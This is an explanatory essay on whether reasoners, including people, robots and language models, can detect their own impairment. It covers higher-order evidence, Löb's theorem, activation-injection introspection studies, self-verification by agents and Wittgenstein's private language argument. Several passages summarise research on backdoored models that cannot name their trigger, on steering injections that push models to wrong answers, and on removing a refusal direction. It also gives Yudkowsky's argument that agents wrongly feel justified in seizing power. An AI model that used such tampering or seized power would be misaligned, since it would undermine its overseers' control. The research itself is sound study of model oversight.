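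Degrees of confidence lead to the same problem. Suppose a doctor is 99.5% sure that her patient has a blocked artery, and she knows how sure she is. To be consistent, she has to put the chance that she is wrong at 0.5%, even though 5% would be a modest estimate of how often very confident doctors make mistakes. If she applies that estimate to herself, she has to become less sure of the diagnosis.

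Egan and Elga advise giving up the beliefs in question. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) discusses their example of a traveller who is reliably wrong about which way to turn at difficult junctions, even when he tries to compensate. He should stop forming opinions about which way to go. He will then be ignorant but no longer an anti-expert. This advice does not always work. Suppose he also knows that whenever he has no opinion, the correct turn is left. If he has no opinion, he can infer that he should turn left. But as soon as he believes that, he has reason to think he is wrong, so there is no opinion he can settle on.

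Egan and Elga say that the evidence should lead someone to believe that she *has been* an anti-expert. The encyclopedia objects that if she thinks the problem affects only her past self, she has no reason to follow their advice and change what she believes now. One possible answer is that she can believe she would probably be wrong if she kept relying on the same method. This gives her a reason to stop without implying that her new, more cautious opinion is wrong.

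In practice people may be unable to give up a belief. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that it is not always irrational to consider oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases where doing so makes real people more rational. Christensen offers a similar case, in which a credible psychologist tells someone that he underestimates the intelligence of people with certain accents, that his attempts to compensate will fail, and that he cannot stop making such judgements. Accepting this will make his beliefs inconsistent, but refusing to accept it might be worse. The argument against believing oneself to be an anti-expert shows that something is wrong with a person's beliefs, but not that this belief is the one to give up.

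### Evidence of one's own impairment

Most evidence that our judgement is poor is less paradoxical. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor has diagnosed a patient and prescribed medication when a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor's lack of sleep is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged their other evidence. The patient's symptoms have not changed, but it seems sensible for the doctor to be less confident and recheck the diagnosis.

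Christensen uses a stranger case to show what is unusual about this. In it, I volunteer for an experiment on a drug that impairs people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. The 80% of people who are affected almost always get the wrong answer but feel normal and extremely confident, while the other 20% are immune. I drink a coffee and then solve a practice puzzle. From the premises that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, I conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell me that the drug was in the coffee.

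Suppose I am in fact immune and my reasoning was perfect. Christensen thinks I should still become much less confident in my answer. The facts in the puzzle guarantee that answer, and the news about the coffee doesn't weaken the guarantee. A friend who knows about the coffee but didn't drink any can remain certain. But I have to set aside, or "bracket", at least some of my reasons, because I can't trust my own assessment of them.

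I might argue instead that I got the right answer, people affected by the drug get wrong answers, and therefore I am probably immune. Like Roxanne, I would be using the reasoning in question as evidence of its own reliability. The volunteers affected by the drug could argue the same way, and in Christensen's story some do, on video. However, my case is distinguishable from theirs, because my answer is right and theirs are wrong. Anyone who can reason properly could tell us apart from our written answers, but it is in doubt whether I can judge mine correctly.

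### Whether sound reasoning should win

Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should change a belief that someone in fact reached by good reasoning. Christensen reports a wide range of opinions about the drug case: some people think the reasoner should be no more than 20% confident in the answer, some think the reasoner should remain fully confident, and others choose something in between.

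Lowering one's confidence works better as a general policy. In a hypothetical group of 100 volunteers, 80 are affected and wrong, and 20 are immune and right. Each volunteer's penalty is the square of the gap between their confidence and the truth, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average penalty is 0.80 if everyone stays certain and 0.16 if everyone drops to 20% confidence (0.64 for each immune volunteer and 0.04 for each of the others). A policy of staying certain only if you reasoned correctly would do better still, but the affected volunteers would also think they had reasoned correctly.

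The opposing argument is that a policy designed for people who might be impaired does not determine what the evidence supports. An immune volunteer who becomes doubtful has given up a conclusion that follows from known facts. Christensen agrees that this is a real loss, but he thinks every option open to the volunteer violates some ideal of good reasoning, and that lowering confidence is usually the best option. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware* he considers the rival view that a pilot who may be short of oxygen can stay confident in her calculations.

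Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues against a principle that he thinks lies behind many popular theories. The principle is that once I know I have judged the evidence to support a conclusion, the evidence adds nothing to the fact that I made that judgement. A tired doctor would then have to ignore the patient's symptoms and treat her own diagnosis as the opinion of someone who hasn't slept. If Weatherson is right, the symptoms still count for something. This leaves open the answers between 20% and complete confidence, but doesn't show which is correct.

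Another objection to Christensen is that a single rule may specify the right response to every combination of evidence, including evidence that the reasoner is drugged or short of sleep. Someone who followed this rule would not have to set any evidence aside. Christensen accepts that such a rule might exist but thinks it would hide the conflict without resolving it, much as a rule for when to break a promise does not make promises worthless.

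### Deciding before the impairment

Whether a reasoner should trust its assessment can also depend on when it makes it. In Christensen's example, a scientist will get an experiment's results on Monday morning. On Sunday she judges that a certain result would strongly support her theory, and that it would do so equally if someone drugged her breakfast on Monday, since the drug has nothing to do with the theory. But if she gets that result on Monday and learns that she has been drugged, she should not trust her assessment of it. On Sunday she can see that in this situation the theory would probably be true, but she would be right not to be confident in it.

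If the scientist clearly remembered on Monday what she had concluded on Sunday, she could rely on that judgement instead. Christensen rules this out by supposing that the drug may also distort memories. A signed note from Sunday might still help if she could read it correctly.

Yudkowsky recommends a similar precaution in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), where he describes people as running on "corrupted hardware". He suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should seize power for the good of their group, and then to use that power for themselves. People would therefore tend to feel that taking power was right whether or not it was, just as Roxanne would record agreement with either gauge, so the feeling is poor evidence. Yudkowsky's remedy is to follow a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating appears likely to benefit everyone.

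People can follow a rule against seizing power without detecting their own bias while it is affecting them. They need only know that such biases are common in a certain kind of situation and be able to recognise that situation. The rule will be wrong on the rare occasions when seizing power really would be best. People also choose their rules with the same brains, so the rule works only if the bias is weaker when they choose it than when they are tempted to break it.

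### When a formal system proves its own consistency

Mathematicians have studied a precise version of self-checking. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, and a proof is a list of steps that a computer can check. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Since proofs are finite strings of symbols, mathematicians can encode them as numbers, so a system that deals with arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, including the claim that it is consistent.

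Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955, Martin Löb proved the more general result that, for any statement S, such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only if it already proves S.

Gödel's result follows from Löb's. Since 0 does not equal 1, the claim "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that the system does not prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this claim only if it proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

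A system's proof of its own consistency gives no reason to trust the system. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. If every consistent system could also prove its own consistency, the proof would exist in either case and, like a hundred agreements with Roxanne's gauge, would not tell us which kind of system we had. Gödel's theorem shows that, among the systems it covers, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that the system was inconsistent.

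*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes how Löb's theorem also causes difficulties for a program that has to approve its own replacement. Suppose an AI program takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, and it is meant to build a successor that works the same way. The program would have to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the program from proving this in general. It can prove this for a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

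### What the theorems leave open

Gödel's theorem still allows a system's consistency to be proved from outside the system. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that arithmetic itself cannot prove. Someone who doubted that principle could ask for a proof of it too. A consistent system can also prove limited claims about itself, such as that no proof shorter than a million symbols leads to a contradiction. In principle it can do this by checking every such proof, though there are far too many to check in practice.

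Consistency is also much weaker than reliability. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", even though the new system then proves something false. Similarly, a thermostat that always reads 2 degrees low can have a consistent log.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to formal systems and what they can prove. People have inconsistent beliefs, change their minds and rely on evidence that falls short of proof. The theorems do not show that fallible agents can't find their own errors. A tired doctor who wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis can look up how often tired doctors make mistakes, or ask a colleague, and the theorems give no reason to think this won't work. The faults in a biased thermometer and a drugged volunteer are also unrelated to incompleteness.

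### Self-trust without proof

A reasoner that can't prove its own consistency may still become confident of it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them as it proves more theorems. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 90 cents represents a probability of 90%. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

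Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm gains limited confidence in its axioms. Each day, it assigns a probability to the claim that no proof up to a certain length derives a contradiction from the axioms. That length may grow far faster than the algorithm's ability to check proofs. If the axioms are consistent, this probability approaches 1 as the days go on. If it did not, a trader could keep buying the claims at a discount and collect a dollar whenever the algorithm eventually proved one. But the probability that no proof of any length derives a contradiction approaches a limit below 1, because the axioms do not prove that claim.

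The algorithm also trusts its future probabilities. Assuming it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives that statement a probability of roughly 90% or higher today. Unlike Roxanne's record, the results behind this trust could have gone the other way, since a contradiction might have appeared or an earlier probability might have proved badly wrong.

These guarantees apply in the long run and set no limit on how many days the algorithm needs before its probabilities are reliable. They also assume that it runs exactly as designed. If a memory fault changed the prices overnight, the algorithm's trust today in tomorrow's prices would be misplaced, and it could not use the theorem to detect the error.

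## What impaired people and AI models notice about themselves

In Christensen's example, the tired doctor doubts a diagnosis only after a nurse points out how long the doctor has been awake. Without the nurse, the doctor would have to notice the effects of tiredness alone. Researchers have tested whether people with impaired brains can notice their own impairment, and more recently whether AI models can detect changes to their own internal states.

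To repair themselves, people and models must notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, and correct it. They can have one of these abilities without the others, just as a checksum can detect an error but not identify or correct it.

### Too little sleep or oxygen

In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults who stayed in a laboratory. Some had 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three nights without sleep. They took regular tests, including one in which they pressed a button as soon as a signal appeared. Responses slower than half a second counted as lapses.

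The people with 4 or 6 hours in bed had more and more lapses over the two weeks. By the end, their deficits were equivalent to those caused by up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first but then changed little, and did not clearly differ between the two groups.

The participants noticed that they were short of sleep, but apparently didn't notice that their performance was still getting worse. They may have come to treat feeling tired as normal, which would mean the standard behind their ratings had drifted. The evidence for this is indirect, because a sleepiness rating is not an estimate of how many signals someone has missed.

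Lack of oxygen impairs people much faster. At 25,000 feet, a pilot without extra oxygen typically has three to five minutes before they can no longer act usefully. Judgement is one of the first things to suffer, and some people feel euphoric, so a pilot can feel fine while flying badly. Air forces therefore let trainees experience the effects under supervision, either in a low-pressure chamber or by breathing air with less oxygen. Trainees learn their own early symptoms, such as tingling or light-headedness, and practise switching to oxygen as soon as one appears.

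This kind of self-detection can work because the pilot decides on the response while thinking clearly and later needs only to recognise a symptom such as a tingling hand. But trainees in a chamber know that their oxygen is about to fall, so they can recognise the symptoms more easily than they could on an ordinary flight.

### Patients who do not know they are paralysed

Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke insist that they can move normally. A patient may claim to have just raised the paralysed arm. Neurologists call this anosognosia, and it is more common when the damage is in the right half of the brain, which controls the left side of the body.

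Some stroke patients are unaware that one side of their body is weak or paralyzed, a condition called anosognosia. Estimates of its frequency among patients with such weakness range from about 10% to nearly 60%, partly because researchers define it differently. Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath argued in 2005 that patients who don't mention a weak arm but acknowledge it when asked should not be counted as having anosognosia. By that definition, the figure is 10 to 18%. Many patients regain awareness within days or weeks.

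One explanation is that the brain predicts what an intended movement will feel like but no longer compares the intended movement with the actual one, so the patient mistakes the prediction for the movement. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this idea in 2008 by showing patients a realistic artificial hand. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they had expected the experimenter to move it. The study had only eight patients, four of them with anosognosia.

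Other explanations include loss of feeling, inattention to one side of the body, damage to the ability to revise beliefs, and psychological denial. None seems sufficient alone. For example, some people lose all feeling in a limb and still know it is paralysed.

Seeing an impairment from a different view can help a person notice it. Fotopoulou and colleagues described in 2009 a woman who had denied her paralysis after a stroke but recognised it immediately when she watched a video of herself, and remained aware of it. Her ability to recognise a paralysed person must have survived the stroke, but she had not been applying it to herself.

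### Inserting a thought into a language model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Researchers can alter these activations while the model is running and then ask it whether anything is unusual. Since they know what they changed, they can tell whether the answer is right. "Noticing" here means only that the model's answer depends on the change in the right way, and implies nothing about conscious experience.

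Anthropic announced the best-known experiments of this kind in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and Lindsey (2026) describes them in full in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for the word "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that an experimenter could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to the activations in one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

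Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the tests, reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials when the thought was injected at the best layer and strength. To count as a success, the answer also had to be coherent, and the model had to report the thought before using the word itself, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one.

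The lack of false alarms makes a "yes" informative, although 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A "no" is much less informative. If half of all trials contain an injection, and the model answers "no" whenever it fails to detect one, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

Some of the failures resemble anosognosia. When the pattern for "ocean" was injected, the model answered that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At higher strengths, the model talked about the injected concept instead of answering the question. With "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. An injection therefore has to be strong enough for the model to detect but weak enough for it to answer sensibly.

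The explanation in the prompt also mattered. Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections. "Yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% when he injected a concept, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised what was happening. A system with a real fault would usually not be given such an explanation either.

### When the injection corrupts the standard

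The injected word "bread" intrudes on the model's processing, but the model does not use it as a standard for checking anything. Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the problem of a corrupted standard. He inserted "bread" into one of the model's own replies, where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply. The model now accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently checked whether it meant to say the word by comparing the text with its earlier activations, and the injection had made the two match.

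This is the same failure as a checksum computed from data that were already wrong. The model's check could detect a word that somebody else had put in its reply, but the model had no separate way to tell that somebody had also altered the record of its intentions.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and counted how often a model correctly reported an injection separately from how often it correctly named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does the same for a smaller model, Gemma3-27B.

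| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named it correctly | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for the two larger models exclude garbled answers and come from the layer that scored best on each measure, which differed between measures for Qwen. They are therefore not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, but they show that the models noticed injections much more often than they identified them.

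The wrong names had little to do with the injected concepts. Of 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen, 3,542 were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guesses a common, concrete word. Putting the concept word into the model's earlier reply as a hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and noticing by up to 11.4, which suggests that the two abilities rely on partly different processes.

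Evidence from inside Gemma supports this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces noticing an injection to a group of features (recurring patterns in the model's activations) that respond to many different injections. These features switch off others that normally make the model answer "no". Naming what was injected depends mostly on other parts of the model, in later layers.

For the last row of the table, the researchers removed a pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests. The model then reported almost six times as many injections but also began to raise false alarms. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, so some of the "no" answers may reflect this training rather than a failure to detect the change.

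Training also creates the ability to detect injections. Before training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, still showed no difference between the two cases after training to imitate good answers. The difference appeared only after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Signals that never reach the answer

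A model may register a change internally and still answer "no" when asked about it. Lederman and Mahowald estimated how strongly each layer favoured "yes" in trials where the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reversed this. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar hidden signal when researchers inject a pattern during one turn of a conversation, remove it, and ask about it in the next.

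Someone with access to a model's activations can detect a change that the model doesn't report, sometimes even when asked. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments with an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable at the point where it formed its answer. Researchers could train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, asking about the state in various ways produced almost no more reports than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

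### Whether the reports are really about the injection

Lindsey checked whether an injection simply made Claude more likely to say "yes" to anything by asking it unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Smaller models often fail this kind of test. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) could not separate detection of an injection from a general shift towards "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) raises the same problem for small models.

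Experiments on even the large models need careful controls. Lederman and Mahowald found that in many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. In one of the better layers, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The researchers regard Qwen's detection as genuine in the better layers because it reported injections more often than it made these absurd claims.

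In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which one the model detects. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these trials as injections. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

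Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not claim that models are incapable of introspection. A general sensitivity would still be useful for self-checking, even if harmless oddities triggered it, but it would only indicate that something is wrong. If a model can't distinguish a strange prompt from tampering with its activations, its reports won't show operators which one to look for.

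A test without a yes-or-no question avoids the first problem. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three smaller models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The models were asked to give the label of that word or answer "none". When a concept was injected, they found the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

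The models were less reliable when nothing was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 29 of 30 trials when the labels were letters in order, but in only 4 of 30 when they were digits in a random order. A detector whose false-alarm rate depends this much on the labels would be hard to use.

Zou and colleagues also chose the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. When they injected random patterns of the same size instead, the models did worse than chance. Lindsey found that Claude reported random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at much greater strength. This matters because an accidental fault, such as a defective processor core, may look more like a random pattern than like the pattern for a concept such as bread.

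### Detecting tampering without resisting it

Training can make models much better at noticing injected concepts. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, named 71.2% of the concepts correctly, and raised no false alarms.

The trained models recognised only changes like those they had trained on. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, detected about 90% of patterns the researchers made in the usual way, but only 1 to 9% of patterns from three methods whose patterns pointed in quite different directions. It also learned to ignore random noise, because its training examples included noise it was not supposed to report.

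Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa injected patterns that pushed the models towards a particular wrong answer to each of 150 factual questions. All five models gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Part of the explanation is that strong injections made the untrained models produce gibberish, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged Gemma in other ways, lowering its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to 13.0%. Given these differences, the results do not show that noticing an injection makes a model more vulnerable, but they do show that a model can be excellent at detecting injections and still be unable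 to use that ability to correct its answers. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal that produces the report has no effect on the processing that produces the answer.

### Describing a behaviour learned in training

Fine-tuning changes a model's lasting tendencies, whereas an injection changes the model for one conversation. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, published in January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe tendencies acquired through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices or of code with security flaws. None of the examples described the behaviour in words, but the models could often describe it when asked. A model trained to write flawed code described its code as insecure.

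The models did less well with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. They could sometimes tell whether they had a backdoor, but normally could not state the trigger.

Singh and colleagues describe a later study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models reported these weights accurately, and could not have worked them out from the question or general knowledge because the weights were random. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

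These experiments do concern a change in a standard, because a model's attitude to risk or its weights determine which options it considers better. The models can name the new standard, but this does not require noticing that it has changed. A model can report that it is fond of risk without comparing this with its earlier attitude, and its report doesn't show whether its developers wanted it to be.

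The reports could still be useful to developers, who know what they intended the model to do. If a model they trained to write secure code reports that its code is insecure, they have a reason to investigate.

### A robot whose sensors drift

Some AI systems use a world model, a program that predicts the system's next sensor readings from its current readings and the action it takes. If the predictions become much worse than usual, something may have gone wrong. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested whether four simulated walking robots could detect gradual sensor faults this way. The world model, which served as the standard, remained sound, and the fault was in the readings compared with it.

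Each run began with 300 normal steps, which established the usual size of the prediction errors. Hong then added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. Below a certain rate of growth, the detectors almost never raised an alarm, and slightly above it they almost always did. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For the HalfCheetah robot, it was between 0.0003 and 0.004 units per step.

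A larger and more accurate world model did not lower the threshold. The main detector compared each error with the normal variation in errors, and better models had both smaller errors and less variation. More sensitive settings could detect slower drift, but on a robot called Walker2d, detectors also raised false alarms in 12 to 44% of runs with practically no drift.

None of the detectors found an error that rose and fell in a regular 100-step cycle. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative parts cancelling out. But the detectors used squared prediction errors, which are never negative and so can't cancel.

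Another possible explanation is that the regular errors were too small to detect. At a setting of 0.01, the steadily growing error reaches 7 units by the end of a run, while the regular error never exceeds 0.01. Even at the highest setting, the regular error stays at or below 0.5. It also changes so slowly that two successive readings are wrong by almost the same amount, so a prediction based on one may agree well with the next. If this explanation is right, a larger or faster oscillation might be detectable, and the claim that such errors are always invisible would be too strong.

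Detection could come too late to help Hopper, a robot with one leg. At a drift of 0.05 units per step, it fell over after 25 steps on average, but the detector needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift, but the larger drift made it fall sooner and more often.

These detectors flag disagreements between predictions and readings, but they do not identify the cause. The same alarm could come from a bad sensor, an outdated world model or a slippery floor. Each would need a different correction, and Hong did not test any.

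### Finding ordinary mistakes

Most research on how AI models check themselves concerns ordinary mistakes, where nobody has altered the model or its instructions and it only has to recognise that an answer is wrong. Jie Huang and colleagues stated an early, pessimistic view in the title of a 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Models have improved a great deal since, but in newer studies they still produce right answers more reliably than they recognise them.

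Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, gave models 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. Each model produced eight answers to a problem and then chose the one it judged best. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%), so on 11 problems it chose a wrong answer when it had also produced a right one.

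Jain reports that the gap was larger for the stronger of two models, and that taking the most common answer did not solve the problem. A more capable model from another company made better choices, while a weaker one made worse ones. These last differences are only three and two problems out of 86 (3.5 and 2.3 percentage points), so they are much less certain than the gap itself.

Recognising one's mistakes also matters when someone else disagrees. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, told them that other models had chosen differently, and allowed them to revise. Giving up an answer does harm exactly when that answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions has to identify which original answers were right. A model that could do this reliably would have little need for the filter, because it could keep its right answers and change only its wrong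 ones.

Hu measured how well the available signals, such as a model's stated confidence or its activations, separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could block about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the helpful ones too. The models' written reasons for changing their answers did not help distinguish harmful revisions from helpful ones.

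Agents that work on a computer have more evidence about their own work, because they can run tests and look at the results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state on a fresh computer, and ran the official test to see whether the solution was right. They could then compare the result with what the agent's own checks had found.

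| Question | Average over ten agents |
| --- | --- |
| Did the agent check its solution? | 99.53% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check find an error? | 61.43% |
| If the check found an error, was the solution really wrong? | 92.65% |
| If the check found no error, was the solution really right? | 51.52% |
| If the check correctly found an error, did the agent repair it? | 49.36% |

The agents nearly always checked their work, and when they found an error they were usually right. But a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right, partly because most first solutions were wrong. If 30 out of 100 first solutions are right, about 27 of those pass, since the agents passed 90.25% of right solutions. The agents also pass about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, so only about half of the 54 solutions that pass are right.

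The agents also often failed to correct errors they had noticed. Out of 100 wrong solutions, they would detect about 61 and repair about 30 of those. The best agents repaired 75.68% of the errors they detected, and the worst repaired 23.65%. Checking was still worthwhile, since the share of right solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

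Luo and colleagues used a stronger model to teach three smaller ones to check their solutions better. After a smaller model produced a solution, the stronger model took over to test and repair it. The researchers kept the attempts that passed the official test and trained the smaller model to imitate the stronger model's part. The share of tasks the smaller models completed rose by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. The smaller models learned better ways to look for errors, but they learned them from examples the researchers had selected using the official test.

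## Whether a thinker can tell that its words have changed meaning

The official tests that exposed the agents' mistakes meant the same thing throughout the experiment. But people and machines often state their standards in words, and what a word refers to can gradually change while the word and the rules that mention it stay the same. This is called semantic drift. Someone whose words have drifted can carefully follow an old rule, check the result against it, and find nothing wrong.

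### A diary of one sensation

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a certain sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation while writing the sign and hopes to remember the connection.

The example tests whether anyone could have a language that nobody else could ever understand because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. A secret code doesn't count, because other people could learn to read it. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument*, mentions the diarist Samuel Pepys, who wrote partly in a code that other people eventually read.

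Philosophers call Wittgenstein's reasoning the private language argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Concentrating on the sensation gives "S" a meaning only if the diarist later remembers the connection correctly.
2. He can remember it correctly only if being right differs from seeming to himself to be right.
3. Nothing in the diary makes that difference, so whatever seems right to him will count as right.
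4. "S" therefore has no correct or incorrect use, and so no meaning.

The diarist might try to check one memory against another. In section 265, Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure when a train leaves and recalls a page of the timetable. He replies that the remembered page confirms nothing if it can't itself be tested. He compares this to buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that a report in it is true. Every copy would carry the report whether it was true or false, so the extra copies test it no better than Roxanne's hundred readings test her fuel gauge.

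### Forgetting a meaning and never having had one

On one reading of the argument, "S" had a meaning on the first day, and the danger is that the diarist's memory may later fail and he may write "S" for a different sensation that seems the same to him. He would then be like the thermostat with the biased sensor.

This reading makes step 4 hard to defend, because an error that nobody can detect is still an error. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, discusses the complaint that Wittgenstein confuses the absence of a distinction with the diarist's inability to draw it. Garrett thinks the step is less objectionable than it looks. There may well be facts about distant galaxies that nobody can discover, but it is odder to suppose that a language contains differences of meaning that its speakers could never detect.

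Law thinks the step fails. He describes a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After several weeks the prisoner wonders whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He has no note to consult and nobody to ask. But he has been marking the days with rats, so if he sees another and writes "!", he uses the sign correctly. Law concludes that following a rule requires a reliable ability, and that a person can have this ability without being able to check it.

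The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* rejects the reading on which the diarist's problem is faulty memory. It argues that the problem arises on the first day, because attending to something and producing a sign does not settle what the sign means. Law illustrates this with the invented word "tove", said while pointing at a pencil. It could mean pencil, yellow, wooden, or anything that weighs less than 500 grams. People who already have words for colours and tools can make clear which they mean, but the diarist is supposed to be starting a language from nothing, and he would have to take even the word "sensation" from the language he shares with others.

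If nothing on the first day determined what would count as having S again, remembering that day can't help. Even an inaccurate memory has to be of something that existed independently of it. Someone who misremembers a train time, for example, is wrong about a printed timetable. On the encyclopedia's reading, there is no independent fact about what S meant for the diarist to misremember.

Law's prisoner example doesn't answer this version of the argument, because rats come and go regardless of what the prisoner remembers. The encyclopedia accepts that a Robinson Crusoe, isolated from birth, might name the things around him. Law's other objection is that public language can't have begun with someone pointing at a rock and grunting either, since that would have been just as ambiguous. It must have started some other way, and nobody has shown that a private language couldn't start that way too.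 This is a fair complaint about a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that a private language is possible.

If the problem is memory, as one reading has it, the diarist has a standard that may have gone wrong without his knowing. If "S" never had a meaning, as the other has it, he has no standard, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has drifted. According to the encyclopedia, every interpretation of these passages is controversial, including its own.

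### Perfect memory

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that perfect memory would not solve. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains it with the word "green". Even if you could recall everything you have ever said, done, thought or felt, a sceptic could ask how you know that by "green" you used to mean green rather than "grue", which applies to green things until next New Year's Day and to blue things afterwards. All your uses of the word so far fit both meanings.

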